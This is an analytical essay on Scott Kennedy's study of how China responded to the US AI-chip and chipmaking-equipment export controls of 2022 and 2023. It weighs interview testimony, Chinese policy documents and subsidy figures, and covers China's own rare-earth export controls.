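# Scott Kennedy on China's response to the US chip export controls of 2022 and 2023

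## The US chip controls and how Kennedy studies China's response

On 7 October 2022 the United States cut China off from the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and from the machines Chinese factories would need to make them. It tightened the rules on 17 October 2023. These October controls are export controls, which forbid anyone to send listed goods, software or know-how abroad, or to listed buyers, without a government licence. Scott Kennedy, a specialist on Chinese business and industrial policy at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy research institute in Washington, has studied such restrictions from the Chinese side. What did China do because of the controls, and did the controls achieve their purpose?

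The main difficulty is showing that China did something because of the controls. China had wanted to make its own advanced chips, and had been funding the effort, for many years before 2022, so a new Chinese fab (a factory that makes chips) in 2023 may be largely a result of the controls or have nothing to do with them. The purpose of the controls is also unclear, since US officials described it in more than one way.

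### What the rules restrict

The first announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls. It covers chips, the equipment for making them, and the people who help make them.

The 2022 rules restricted an AI chip only if it could both perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, as CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explained that October. The rules included the second condition because companies train large AI models on many chips linked together in a data centre. Fast chips that work alone, such as those in games consoles, could still go to China. Sellers needed a licence to export a chip that met both conditions, and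 officials told them to expect a refusal. This applied whether the buyer was a Chinese military institute, a Chinese internet company or an American firm with a data centre in China.

Washington had tried a narrower control in 2015, when the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres, including the National University of Defense Technology. Direct sales ended, but the university got the forbidden chips through shell companies and kept building world-class supercomputers with them. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to make commercial technology available to the military, made it even harder to separate military buyers from civilian ones, and by 2022 the Biden administration had stopped trying to do so for this class of chip.

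For equipment, the Bureau drew its lines by what a fab in China makes. A licence became necessary to supply any fab that produces:

- logic chips, the kind that compute, with modern three-dimensional transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below (a smaller number means a newer, finer process);
- DRAM, a computer's short-term memory, at 18 nanometres or less;
- NAND, its long-term memory, with 128 layers or more.

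Chinese-owned fabs face a presumption of denial, while the Bureau decides case by case for fabs in China that belong to multinationals. The restricted technology was already behind the industry's frontier. Intel began mass production at 14 nanometres in 2014. SMIC, China's leading foundry (a firm that makes chips others design), already had a 14-nanometre production line when the rules came out.

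The limits on people took effect on 12 October, five days after the equipment rules. They bar "US persons" from supporting the development or production of chips at these advanced fabs without a licence. Chipmaking equipment needs its supplier's engineers on site to advise, find faults and make repairs, so a fab that keeps its machines but loses the engineers may have to slow or halt production. The Bureau also required licences for parts that would help China build its own chipmaking equipment.

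### Why Dutch and Japanese firms came into it

American companies dominate some stages of chipmaking, but the Dutch firm ASML and the Japanese firm Tokyo Electron make equipment that advanced fabs need. If American suppliers alone had stopped selling, Chinese fabs could have kept buying from ASML and Tokyo Electron.

The foreign direct product rule applies US controls to goods made abroad with certain US technology, software or equipment. If a Chinese company designs an AI chip and asks an advanced foundry outside China to make it, the chip falls under US law because all such foundries use American machines. A foundry that ignores the law risks losing its supply of American equipment. The United States had already used the rule against Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and had forced its chip design arm out of the market for several years.

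Huawei was a target because it was on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US technology. The 2022 rules extended the licence requirement to more foreign-made goods for 28 Chinese organisations already on the list. Kennedy (2026), in *The Power of Innovation*, counts almost 3,200 entries on the list, well over 1,000 of them Chinese, with 185 for Huawei because the department lists each subsidiary separately.

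The history of the controls is more complicated for chipmaking machines than for chips. Kennedy writes that the United States asserted jurisdiction beyond its borders in October 2022 and so required ASML and Tokyo Electron to withhold their most advanced technology. This account leaves out several steps. Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher, in CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, point out that a machine built outside the United States could still go legally to an advanced Chinese fab, provided that no US person took part in making, selling, installing or servicing it. Washington closed that route only in 2024, with a new foreign direct product rule for equipment. Until then it relied on persuasion. Emily Benson, in CSIS's *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls*, traces the Japanese and Dutch licensing rules to a three-way arrangement of January 2023, and in March of that year the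 Netherlands agreed to restrict ASML's most advanced deep ultraviolet machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. These steps matter for measuring the effect of the controls, because the restrictions had gaps that closed over two years, and Chinese chipmakers had been buying equipment far beyond their normal needs in expectation of them.

### The 2023 update

Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, showed most clearly that the 2022 controls had a gap. They covered only chips that exceeded two limits, and Nvidia's A100 exceeded both. Nvidia therefore made a version for China, the A800, and slowed the links between chips to 400 gigabytes a second. This brought the A800 within one of the limits, so it was legal to sell. It could still do complex AI work, and according to William Reinsch and two colleagues, in CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export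 Controls Update* (2023), it became a top seller in China.

The update of October 2023 dropped the link-speed condition. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), computing power alone is now enough to put a chip under control, and the A800 has enough to be covered. The Bureau also added a measure called performance density, which is computing power divided by the area of the chip. Without it, a designer could have split one powerful chip into several small ones, each under the limit. On the Bureau's scale of total processing performance, a chip falls into the strictest class at 4,800, or at 1,600 if its density is 5.92 or more. For some chips just below these thresholds, exporters must notify the government, which has 25 days to decide whether to require a licence. Harithas and Schumacher quote Gina Raimondo,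 then commerce secretary, as telling companies that if they redesigned a chip around the new limits too, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

The Bureau also tightened the rules on buyers. Any company headquartered in China now needs a licence to receive these chips anywhere in the world, so it can no longer avoid the controls by buying through a foreign subsidiary. The Bureau extended licence requirements to about forty more countries through which chips might reach China. It also controlled more types of equipment and put 13 more Chinese entities on the Entity List, including the AI chip designers Biren and Moore Threads. Chinese companies could still rent time on controlled chips in data centres abroad, a large gap on which the Bureau only asked for public comment.

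### Two accounts of the purpose

The official purpose of the controls is military. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2022 that China uses advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons of mass destruction and other advanced arms, to speed up military decisions and planning, and to commit human rights abuses. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, made the same case in a speech on the National Security Strategy on 12 October 2022 (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). He called the restrictions "carefully tailored" and connected them with a phrase that think tanks had used for years, "small yard, high fence", which means strictly controlling the few technologies that matter most to security while trade in everything else continues.

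Sullivan had described a wider aim a month earlier, at a technology summit on 16 September. He said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022) that the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies, but that this "sliding scale" no longer suited the times. He said the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips.

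These aims call for different evidence. To judge whether the controls keep certain chips out of Chinese weapons, one has to know what is in those weapons, and outsiders mostly do not. To judge whether they maintain a large lead, one can compare Chinese chips with the world's best each year. The controls could succeed at one aim and fail at the other, since a small number of smuggled chips might meet an army's needs while the commercial industry falls behind. It is also unclear how small the yard was. CSIS's account of the October 2022 controls argued that the administration meant to push Chinese chipmaking below the level it had already reached, and a year later Benson saw a much higher fence around a slowly expanding yard. Kennedy's evidence is mainly about the lead, though his 2026 report has a chapter on military-civil fusion, where he acknowledges how hard it is to get the data.

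### Kennedy's work before the controls

Kennedy holds the Trustee Chair in Chinese Business and Economics at CSIS and has been travelling to China for 38 years. From 2000 to 2014 he was a professor at Indiana University, where he founded a research centre on Chinese politics and business. His first major book, *The Business of Lobbying in China* (2005), is about how companies lobby the Chinese government. He has spent years watching Chinese firms argue with Chinese officials, so he is unlikely to assume that the two want the same thing when Washington imposes a sanction.

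Kennedy moved from studying lobbying to studying industrial policy, the state's use of money and rules to build up chosen industries. CSIS's list of his publications includes *The Fat Tech Dragon* (2017) and *China's Uneven High-Tech Drive* (February 2020), a volume he edited. In August 2022, two months before the first controls, he published a commentary titled "China Is the Wrong Industrial Policy Model for the United States". In 2020 he had recommended a "goldilocks approach" that combined targeted curbs with cooperation among many countries, rather than cutting ties. This earlier work suggests that by October 2022 he already doubted that Chinese state money reliably buys technology, and already favoured narrow restrictions.

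Kennedy's judgements have lasted very well on aircraft but less well on electric cars. In 2020 he called COMAC, China's state-owned maker of airliners, a minor leaguer, and six years later he saw no reason to change his mind. His 2018 titles described China's push into electric cars as a "risky drive" and an "expensive gamble", but by November 2020 he was asking about a coming trade war over China's advances. In *The Power of Innovation* he treats the industry as China's great disruptive success, and admits that such a transformation had seemed "entirely unlikely even five years ago". His verdict on chips is much less favourable to China, and his experience with electric cars is a reason to treat that kind of verdict as tentative.

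### His three kinds of evidence

Kennedy likes to joke that his main research method is "jet lag". For the 2026 report, which took eight years, he and his team interviewed business executives, engineers, officials and people from industry associations in China, the United States and elsewhere, and he visited factories. In November and December 2022, soon after the first controls came out, he also wrote travelogues from China about quarantine and life under the zero-Covid rules.

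Interviews can uncover things that people won't put in writing. COMAC claims more than 1,000 orders for its C919 airliner, but Kennedy's sources told him that the Chinese airlines behind these orders do not really want the plane and would prefer to fly only Boeing and Airbus. However, he promised all his sources anonymity, so readers cannot tell how many people said something or what they stood to gain by saying it. A Chinese executive has a motive to tell an American visitor that US sanctions are backfiring, whether or not he believes it, and so does an American supplier who has lost his Chinese customers. Factory visits have a similar flaw, since the host chooses the tour. At the carmaker BYD in July 2025, for example, Kennedy saw a sports car that jumps and was not sure what anyone would use it for.

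His second source is the written record of Chinese policy, which includes five-year plans, catalogues of favoured industries and leaders' speeches. Because these are dated, he can compare what Beijing wanted before and after a US measure. Kennedy insists that they are evidence only of aims, and his favourite example is the ballpoint pen. In 2015 China's premier complained that the country had to import the tips of its pens. The state then provided more than $20 million in support, and in 2017 a state-owned steelmaker announced that it had mastered the technique. China's imports of pen tips were still growing as of 2023, so anyone relying on the policy documents and the announcement would have wrongly concluded that the effort had succeeded.

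Industry data are the third source for Kennedy's work on chips. They cover market shares, research spending and the capabilities of each firm's products, and they show where Chinese companies stand against their rivals but not why. Chinese subsidies, US controls and the progress of foreign competitors all changed during the same years, and market share figures cannot separate their effects. Estimates also depend on definitions. Kennedy and two CSIS colleagues estimated in 2022 that China spent 1.73 per cent of its economic output on industrial policy in 2019, against 0.39 per cent for the United States. With slightly looser assumptions and a few more items, such as government purchasing, the Chinese figure rises to about 4.9 per cent. Some of his chip figures come from the Semiconductor Industry Association, which lobbies for US chip companies and warned in 2023 against "overly broad, unilateral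 controls". The association is not neutral, though that does not make its numbers wrong.

Kennedy's main statements on the controls, and on the Chinese industry they aim at, are these:

- **November 2022:** a CSIS event, the month after the first rules.
- **November 2024:** "How America's War on Chinese Tech Backfired", an essay in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*.
- **March 2026:** *The Power of Innovation*, his longest treatment, paid for mainly by the Smith Richardson Foundation.
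- **April 2026:** "Reining in the Export Control Arms Race", a commentary with Kate Koren, Philip Luck and Ilaria Mazzocco.

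## What Chinese officials, firms and analysts told Kennedy

Kennedy was in China when the first controls came out in October 2022. He arrived on the mainland on 7 September, spent ten days in quarantine, and then had about a month for meetings before flying home on 17 October. Only the last ten days of the trip followed the announcement, so much of what he heard about American technology policy probably concerned older measures, such as the sanctions on Huawei.

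Kennedy's visit was half of an exchange with Wang Jisi, the founding president of Peking University's Institute of International and Strategic Studies and a leading Chinese expert on US relations. Wang had spent five weeks in America in February and March. CSIS's *U.S.–China Scholarly Exchange* describes Kennedy as the first member of Washington's policy community to visit China since the pandemic began. He spent three weeks in Beijing and one in Shanghai, and met officials, business leaders and academics.

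On 8 October 2022, the day after the United States issued the controls, Kennedy met Xie Feng, a Chinese vice foreign minister. Because Beijing is twelve hours ahead of Washington, Xie's ministry had had only hours to study the rules. According to Science and Technology Daily (2022), a Chinese state newspaper, Xie encouraged scholars from both countries to communicate more. A vice minister might say that to any visiting scholar, so the remark isn't evidence of how the ministry reacted to the controls.

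### The charge of containment

Kennedy described the trip at an event in Washington on 15 November 2022, where Wang asked the questions. According to the transcript, CSIS's *A Washingtonian in Beijing* (2022), some people kept to the official line even when they were alone with him. They blamed the United States "a hundred percent" for the decline in relations, accused it of trying to contain China and keep it down, and defended China's political system. Kennedy wasn't surprised that people disagreed with him in private.

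Some of Kennedy's Chinese contacts talked of containment with nobody else in the room. That makes it more likely that they believed the charge than if they had made it only in front of colleagues, when it could have been a show of loyalty. But a careful person may stay careful with a foreigner in any setting.

Kennedy and Wang (2023) write in *America and China Need to Talk* that Chinese officials seemed convinced that Washington wanted, in Xi Jinping's words, to "contain, surround, and suppress China". In the officials' account, this effort began with alleged American interference in Xinjiang and Hong Kong in the 2010s, grew to include the Trump administration's tariffs and its sanctions on Huawei and other technology firms, and continued under Biden. Someone who holds this view will see the October controls as the next step in a long campaign, and is unlikely to accept Sullivan's assurance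 that they were "carefully tailored".

Officials also gave a more specific version of the two men's account of broken trust. They said an American president's promises are worth little because Congress or the next president can undo them. So even an official who accepted that the 2022 controls were narrow had a reason to prepare for wider ones, and the 2023 update presumably did not change his mind.

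Kennedy thinks that isolation made all this worse. He told a Stanford conference in 2023 that people in China felt "very estranged" from the United States and the rest of the world, and found it very hard to put themselves in American shoes (*Behind the breakdown in US-China relations*, 2023). He said the same of Washington. His interviews took place at an unusual time, after almost three years in which few Americans had visited China to challenge opinion there.

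### Disagreement over whether China could cope

Kennedy found some people optimistic that China could overcome the technology restrictions and others sceptical. He said opinions in China varied widely on only one other foreign policy subject, Beijing's support for Russia. He did not say how many people took each side, or whether the sceptics were more often engineers, officials or professors.

He also never mentioned the October controls by name at the event, although they were five weeks old. Nobody in the audience asked about them either, and the questions were about tariffs, the American midterm elections, diplomatic contacts and zero-Covid. He reported a split over technology restrictions in general, and it would be a stretch to treat it as a split over the new chip rules in particular.

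Chinese experts on technology policy told Kennedy that invading Taiwan would not give China use of the island's chip fabs, the most advanced in the world, even if the army took the island without firing a shot. Some Americans worried that China might invade partly to get them. The experts said the fabs are too complicated for skilled outsiders to run alone. Suppliers would stop sending materials, and customers would stop placing orders. Equipment suppliers could make production impossible by changing a few lines of code or the temperature in the building.

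These experts were talking about a war, but their reasoning also applies to the limits the October 2022 rules put on American engineers at advanced Chinese fabs. At least some of the Chinese specialists Kennedy met understood the weakness Washington was exploiting.

### What Beijing said in public

ChinaTalk's *China Responds to Chip Export Controls*, written in the second week after the announcement, called the initial public reaction "surprisingly muted" and attributed this partly to timing. The Communist Party opened its 20th National Congress on 16 October, and nobody in China had an interest in drawing attention to a setback for one of the party's main goals. Chips were also an obscure subject, so it was hard to get the public angry about the controls.

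On 14 October, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and abusing export controls to "wantonly hobble Chinese enterprises". She said such measures destabilise supply chains and backfire on the country that imposes them. The China Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body for Chinese chip companies, responded more mildly, saying it was "troubled" and worried about trust between the world's chip firms.

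People outside official channels were more frank, and ChinaTalk found that many independent commentators admitted the effects could be devastating. One leading chip industry account on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, advised fabs to retreat to older chips, because a blacklisted company could more realistically make those with Chinese machines than make 7-nanometre chips with American ones. It argued that China's main problem was now a lack of good Chinese equipment rather than of leading-edge know-how, and that fabs' top goal should be to support domestic suppliers.

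Larry Lang, a Hong Kong-based economist, was more optimistic. He argued that China's enormous market would eventually defeat America's technology. The most popular replies to his post mocked this argument. One asked whether "our market" could produce technology, and another pointed out that by his logic China should already lead in every field. Hu Xijin, the former editor of the nationalist newspaper *Global Times*, thought that China had got used to containment and should simply keep developing.

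The mixture of confidence and doubt that Kennedy heard in private also appeared publicly on Chinese social media, which gives his finding some support that doesn't depend on his anonymous sources.

Beijing responded more forcefully a year later. The Associated Press reported in Fortune on 18 October 2023 that China's Commerce Ministry had called the updated controls "improper" and asked Washington to lift them as soon as possible. The ministry said the controls broke international trade rules and threatened the stability of supply chains, and it promised "all necessary measures" without specifying them. Raimondo and her Chinese counterparts had agreed in August to exchange information about export controls, but a US official said Washington had not discussed the terms of the update with China. American Affairs reported that by March 2024 the foreign minister, Wang Yi, was saying that American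 controls had reached "a bewildering level of unfathomable absurdity".

In its protest, the ministry emphasized harm outside China, citing "huge losses" at American chip companies and damage to firms in other countries. ChinaTalk had noticed the same pattern in 2022, when official statements stressed harm to the world market more than harm to China. A government that wants the controls lifted has good reason to argue this way, since admitting that they hurt would show Washington that they work. Kennedy's private conversations are useful mainly because people could tell him that China might fail, and some did.

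Kennedy seems to have written little about the 2023 update. CSIS's lists of his work on the Chinese economy and on US-China relations include nothing from between late September 2023 and the beginning of January 2024. His account of the tightened controls comes from later trips, when people were discussing American restrictions as a whole rather than one set of rules.

### Firms, entrepreneurs and economists

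One executive told Kennedy that his firm had gone from being "cooks in the kitchen to farmers in the field", which suggests that it used to buy what it needed and now has to develop more of it at home. The remark could be a complaint, since developing supplies is slow and the firm may be bad at it, or a boast, since a firm that makes its own supplies is harder to cut off. It shows that restrictions changed what the firm does, but not whether the firm is better or worse off.

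Chinese AI entrepreneurs were more direct about the harm, telling Kennedy that the loss of Nvidia's chips was hampering them. They also named Huawei as the company most likely to benefit. Both can be true, because a software company suffers when it loses its best supplier, while the supplier's domestic rivals gain customers they could not have won before. The controls therefore affected Chinese firms differently, and someone who interviewed only AI developers would get a gloomier picture than someone who interviewed only chip designers.

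In *Defensive Measures Against China* (2024), Kennedy describes visiting a company on the Entity List whose staff "claimed utter disbelief and surprise" and could not understand why Washington had acted. He allows that they may have been sincere. But the firm worked in an important high-tech sector, probably had links to the Chinese party-state, and had some customers that made the listing understandable. He doubted that the firm deserved a clearer explanation, though he thought the American public did.

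Kennedy's scepticism is reassuring about his method. He reported the firm's plea and then gave reasons not to believe it, although presenting the firm as a blameless victim would have helped his commentary's case that Washington should reconsider its measures.

Kennedy writes that Chinese officials and scholars have consistently defended self-reliance as normal for any country that wants to move into more valuable work. They say foreign information technology may carry security risks that only domestic alternatives can remove. Those who defend the policy against Western critics add that if China always had to use the best technology in the world, it could never develop its own and would remain vulnerable. Some economists he spoke to doubted that self-reliance was wise but mostly kept quiet about it, so published Chinese opinion probably overstates support for the policy.

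An industry source made the most confident claim, telling Kennedy that the two countries' industries were now comparable. Kennedy is much less positive about chips. In his 2026 report, he counts advanced semiconductors among China's failures, though he considers it a failure that disrupts the industry worldwide.

### How far to trust the interviews

One way to judge this testimony is to ask what each speaker stood to gain. The AI entrepreneurs' complaint deserves more weight than most, because a founder who wants investors does not normally volunteer that he lacks the chips he needs. But he might hope an American visitor will relay the complaint to Washington, or want an excuse for a weak product. The blacklisted firm's denial deserves very little weight, because the firm would deny the accusation even if it were true. The claim of parity is harder to judge, since a Chinese executive might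 make it out of pride and an American one to get more government support. The economists took some risk in voicing their doubts, so they probably meant them, though they could still be wrong.

Political caution distorts the evidence in both directions. At one meeting in 2022, a participant began every one of about ten sentences with "Xi Jinping says". This was rare, and Kennedy thought it worth seeing. More often the caution is invisible. A Peking University team led by Wang Jisi, one of the country's most eminent scholars, published a paper that described China as dependent on Western technology in chips, AI and aerospace. It vanished from the internet in less than a day, according to The China Project's *Why did a Peking University paper on China's tech deficiencies get deleted?* The outlet presumed that the authorities had found the paper too negative. An ordinary engineer has even more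 reason to hesitate before telling a foreigner that a Chinese chip is bad.

Kennedy's contacts also knew less about their own government than they used to. In earlier years, people in Beijing could give him some information about leadership politics over dinner, or at least very good rumours. In 2022 they were "blindly guessing", and even the people he had met in Shanghai were surprised when Li Qiang, the city's party chief, rose to a top post. This seriously limits what their accounts can show about the effects of the controls, because an executive who can explain why his own company changed suppliers probably can't say whether Xi would have spent the same money on chips without any American pressure.

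Kennedy came at the invitation of Peking University, on a project meant to revive contact between China and the United States, and the people most hostile to Americans were presumably the least likely to agree to talk to him. Some people did refuse, though he was impressed by how few.

Kennedy defends interviewing people in person as better than the alternatives. He told the CSIS audience that he has done interviews for a living and that video calls are "a nice supplement" but no replacement, partly because people in China worry about who may be listening online. People are most guarded at a first meeting or in a group of strangers, and he learns more from some contacts he has known long enough to see for the tenth or twentieth time. He also wants to be surprised, which seldom happens to someone who has to decide in advance what to ask. *Scholars call for more travel to boost US-China ties*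 (Xu, 2023) quotes him blaming too little travel for "two echo chambers in Beijing and Washington".

An old friend of Kennedy's in China disagreed, saying he no longer needed to visit America because everything was online and the State Department would only give him talking points. Kennedy and Wang reply in *Breaking the Ice* that direct communication is necessary, though not sufficient, for stabilising relations. In their article of the same month, they accept that the two sides could think worse of each other if they knew more.

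Kennedy's repeated meetings with the same people are the strongest part of his case in research on the controls. An interviewer who spoke to the same engineer before and after October 2022 can hear what changed and allow for the engineer's usual optimism or gloom. Kennedy can do this, but his readers mostly cannot, because they do not know which of his anonymous sources he has known for twenty years and which he met only once.

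## Whether US pressure sped up China's self-reliance drive

Kennedy makes his main causal claim in "How America's War on Chinese Tech Backfired", his *Foreign Affairs* essay of November 2024, where he answers no to a US official's question, "Wouldn't they have done all of this anyway?" He argues that Made in China 2025, the industrial plan Beijing issued in 2015, was mainly meant to achieve success in world markets. He says that after the United States began restricting Chinese technology firms, Beijing aimed to build whole supply chains at home, and Chinese companies that had been lukewarm about this joined in.

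Kennedy argues that US pressure increased the speed and scope of China's drive for self-reliance. In his 2026 report, he accepts that China had set this broad goal, and taken many steps towards it, before the US measures. The best available way to test his claim is to compare the dates of Chinese and American policies.

Daniel Castro reaches the same conclusion in an article that ITIF, a Washington think tank, summarises in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (2026). He argues that the restrictions caused China some friction but also accelerated its push for self-sufficiency.

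### What China wanted before the pressure

China issued its first industrial policy for chips in 1994. It created large state-owned companies as national champions, invited foreign firms to open fabs and encouraged joint ventures. Kennedy thinks this achieved little, because the joint ventures made the Chinese partners more dependent on foreign technology. Beijing changed course in 2014 and launched the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund", to promote Chinese firms in every segment of the industry.

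The fund is a problem for Kennedy's argument because supporting domestic firms in every segment already looks like a plan for a domestic supply chain, and Beijing set the fund up four years before Washington cut a major Chinese technology company off from American chips. But Kennedy is describing what the fund did over a decade, so it may have started supporting some of those segments later.

His account of Made in China 2025 has a similar problem. The evidence is an explainer he wrote for CSIS in June 2015, shortly after the plan came out. The plan covered ten sectors and aimed to raise the domestic content of core components and materials to 40 per cent by 2020 and 70 per cent by 2025. Kennedy wrote that the English title captured "the goal of localization", and he expected a push to buy local. But he also wrote that China wanted to occupy the highest parts of global production chains and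 would certainly need foreign companies to supply critical components and technology.

Made in China 2025 aimed from the start both to reduce reliance on foreign technology and to build globally competitive firms, and Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* describes it the same way. The USCC, the commission that advises Congress on China, judged in its report *Made in China 2025* that China had met or exceeded many of its targets for local sourcing and global market share.

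Kennedy's claim that complete self-reliance came later is better supported. A 70 per cent target leaves almost a third of the market to foreigners. Self-reliance became an explicit goal only in the five-year plan for 2021–25. The proposal for the next plan, issued in October 2025, has a section on it and calls for advances across the entire supply chain. China already wanted to replace many imports before there was any serious US pressure, and afterwards it expanded that aim to being able to replace nearly all the important ones.

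### The shock of 2018

Gregory Allen, a CSIS colleague of Kennedy's, agrees that American pressure changed Chinese policy, but thinks the change came well before October 2022. In CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, he dates it to April 2018 and the near-collapse of ZTE, then China's second-largest maker of telecommunications equipment.

ZTE had sold equipment containing American chips to Iran, in breach of US sanctions. It pleaded guilty and paid a $1.2 billion fine in 2017, then broke the terms of the settlement and made false statements about it. Washington responded by barring ZTE from buying American chips. The company could not build its products without them and was close to bankruptcy within months. It survived because Xi asked President Trump to step in.

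Allen offers three kinds of evidence that this changed minds in Beijing. In July 2018 the official newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* ran a series on 35 technologies for which China depended on foreign suppliers, seven of them directly related to chips. That November Xi said that protectionism was forcing China to "travel the road of self-reliance", a phrase state media removed from their international editions. The government also changed its policy, renewing the Big Fund in 2019. In July 2020 the State Council, China's cabinet, exempted most chip companies from most import duties and profit taxes. Officials now directed money at reducing China's dependence on foreign suppliers rather than at the most profitable opportunities.

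Allen doesn't think ZTE was the only cause. He also mentions the sanctions on Huawei, the wider trade war and the Dutch government's refusal to let China have ASML's most advanced machines. All of these came before the October 2022 controls. A senior US official told CSIS that "on a scale of one to ten, China was already an eleven" by then in trying to remove American and allied technology from its chip supply chain.

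The official had an obvious reason to say this, because it implies that the new controls had done the United States very little harm. Still, the dated documents support Allen's view even without the official's statement. They are also fairly consistent with Kennedy's 2026 report, where he calls China's progress in chips "a direct result of U.S. pressure since 2018" and so attributes much of it to measures that Trump took in his first term.

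If Chinese leaders had already decided by 2020 to do whatever it took to become self-reliant, the Biden administration could do little more to provoke them with the October 2022 controls. Allen concludes that Washington could no longer realistically persuade China to abandon self-reliance and needed to make sure the effort failed. Someone can accept all of Kennedy's history and still think the controls were a good idea.

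### The chip fund after October 2022

China's spending could show whether the October controls had an effect, but one of Kennedy's figures is wrong. His 2026 report says the Big Fund invested over $140 billion in the decade after 2014, which is too much for the fund alone. Allen gives $21 billion for the first round in 2014 and $35 billion for the second in 2019. The government announced a third round of $47.5 billion in mid-2024. The three rounds total $103.5 billion, and the third hardly falls within the decade.

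The chart that Kennedy cites explains the discrepancy. It puts China's total spending on chip industrial policy from 2014 to 2023 at $142 billion, based on a report by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association. The $140 billion therefore covers all Chinese support for chips, including local funds, grants, tax breaks and cheap loans. This is consistent with Allen's figures, which include $25 billion in local government funds and more than $50 billion in other subsidies on top of the fund's first two rounds.

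China did not immediately commit large new sums in response to the October 2022 controls. It reportedly considered an extra package of more than 1 trillion yuan ($143 billion), but Bloomberg reported in January 2023 that the plan was on pause. The Big Fund's three rounds came at five-year intervals, so the third was due in about 2024 with or without the controls.

The purpose of the third round is better evidence for Kennedy's argument. The money was supposed to go to China's largest weaknesses, including manufacturing equipment and AI processors, which the October controls restrict. China's catalogue of "strategic emerging industries", which lists the products that qualify for state support, changed in the same direction. The 2012 edition simply listed semiconductor manufacturing. The 2018 edition specifically included lithography equipment of the kind ASML makes, and the 2023 edition covered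 every technology involved in making chips. Kennedy says the American restrictions gave China a "blueprint" for where to concentrate. That seems right to me about the third round, though the catalogue was growing broader in other fields too.

More money and better targets do not guarantee faster progress. Another US official told CSIS that Chinese chip subsidies had already passed "the limit of what the industry could productively absorb". In 2022 Chinese authorities arrested several of the Big Fund's leaders on corruption charges. In the first eight months of that year, 3,470 Chinese chip companies closed, compared with 1,397 in all of 2020.

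### Whether reluctant firms joined in

The October controls probably made more difference to companies than to the government. Kennedy writes that many Chinese firms had been "grudging partners" in self-reliance because they could buy better foreign technology in their own market. A chipmaker that switches to a worse domestic machine loses money. Once it can't buy the foreign machine, it has a commercial reason to help a Chinese supplier improve.

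Allen traces Chinese firms' stockpiling of foreign chips and equipment back to 2018 and uses it to show how early China reacted. It also supports the view that US pressure sped up the self-reliance drive. The firms were clearly worried about losing their suppliers, but a company that hoards foreign machines still prefers them, so many may have been reluctant to switch until the controls left them no choice.

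The number of Chinese firms that needed new suppliers because of US restrictions grew quickly after 2022. Kennedy and his three co-authors report in CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* that Washington added an average of 50 Chinese companies a year to the Entity List from 2019 to 2022, then 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024. Washington listed many of them for helping Russia evade export controls, which had nothing to do with AI chips, but a listed company needs new suppliers whatever the reason.

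Kennedy also points to "Delete A", short for "delete America", an effort to remove American parts from Chinese supply chains. Singling out American parts makes sense mainly as a response to American policy, since a general policy of import replacement would treat Japanese and American parts alike. "Delete A" is weaker evidence of self-reliance, because a firm can replace an American part with a Japanese one.

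The clearest case of a restriction changing Chinese behaviour came in 2025, when the United States stopped exports to China of electronic design automation software, which engineers use to design chips. Beijing redirected funding to Chinese software companies. Washington lifted the ban a few weeks later, but according to the CSIS commentary, Beijing's urgency outlasted it. A short ban with a quick response is easier to interpret than years of overlapping measures. However, the commentary doesn't include the amount of funding redirected, and a sudden halt to all sales of a product might alarm Beijing more than the October controls, which allowed sales below set technical limits.

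### China's own export controls

China's second response was to build its own export controls. It passed an Export Control Law in 2020, modelled heavily on the American system, and in 2023 it began requiring licences to export certain raw materials. The list came to include gallium, germanium, graphite, tungsten and tellurium.

In April 2020, before the October controls, Xi called for making international production chains more dependent on China so that it could deter foreigners from cutting off its supplies. China had already restricted exports of rare earths to Japan in 2010. Rare earths are metals used in magnets and electronics, and China has more than 80 per cent of the world's capacity to refine them.

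In 2025 the two governments used export controls against each other in quick succession:

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Imposes very high tariffs | Adds several rare earths to its control list |
| From mid-May 2025 | Clarifies its rules on Huawei's Ascend AI chips; later restricts chip design software and ethane | Stops rare earth exports to all countries after the Ascend announcement |
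| June 2025 | Agrees to lift the new controls and allow licensed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip | Agrees to license rare earth exports |
| September–October 2025 | Extends its controls to subsidiaries of listed companies | Announces a far wider rare earth regime, covering some goods made abroad |
| After talks in South Korea, autumn 2025 | Suspends the subsidiaries rule for a year | Suspends its new regime for a year |

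Tariffs started this exchange, so the US chip controls are not its main cause, but they did provide a model for China's response. Like the American foreign direct product rule, China's October 2025 regime claimed authority over foreign goods, in this case those containing Chinese rare earths. The Chinese regime also covered certain industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

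China used its own export controls to win concessions from Washington, which agreed to license the H20 and suspended the subsidiaries rule after insisting for years that export controls were a national security matter and not negotiable. These concessions are stronger evidence than the chip subsidies for the argument that American policy backfired, but the tariffs and Washington's willingness to bargain are at least as much to blame as the rules of 2022 and 2023.

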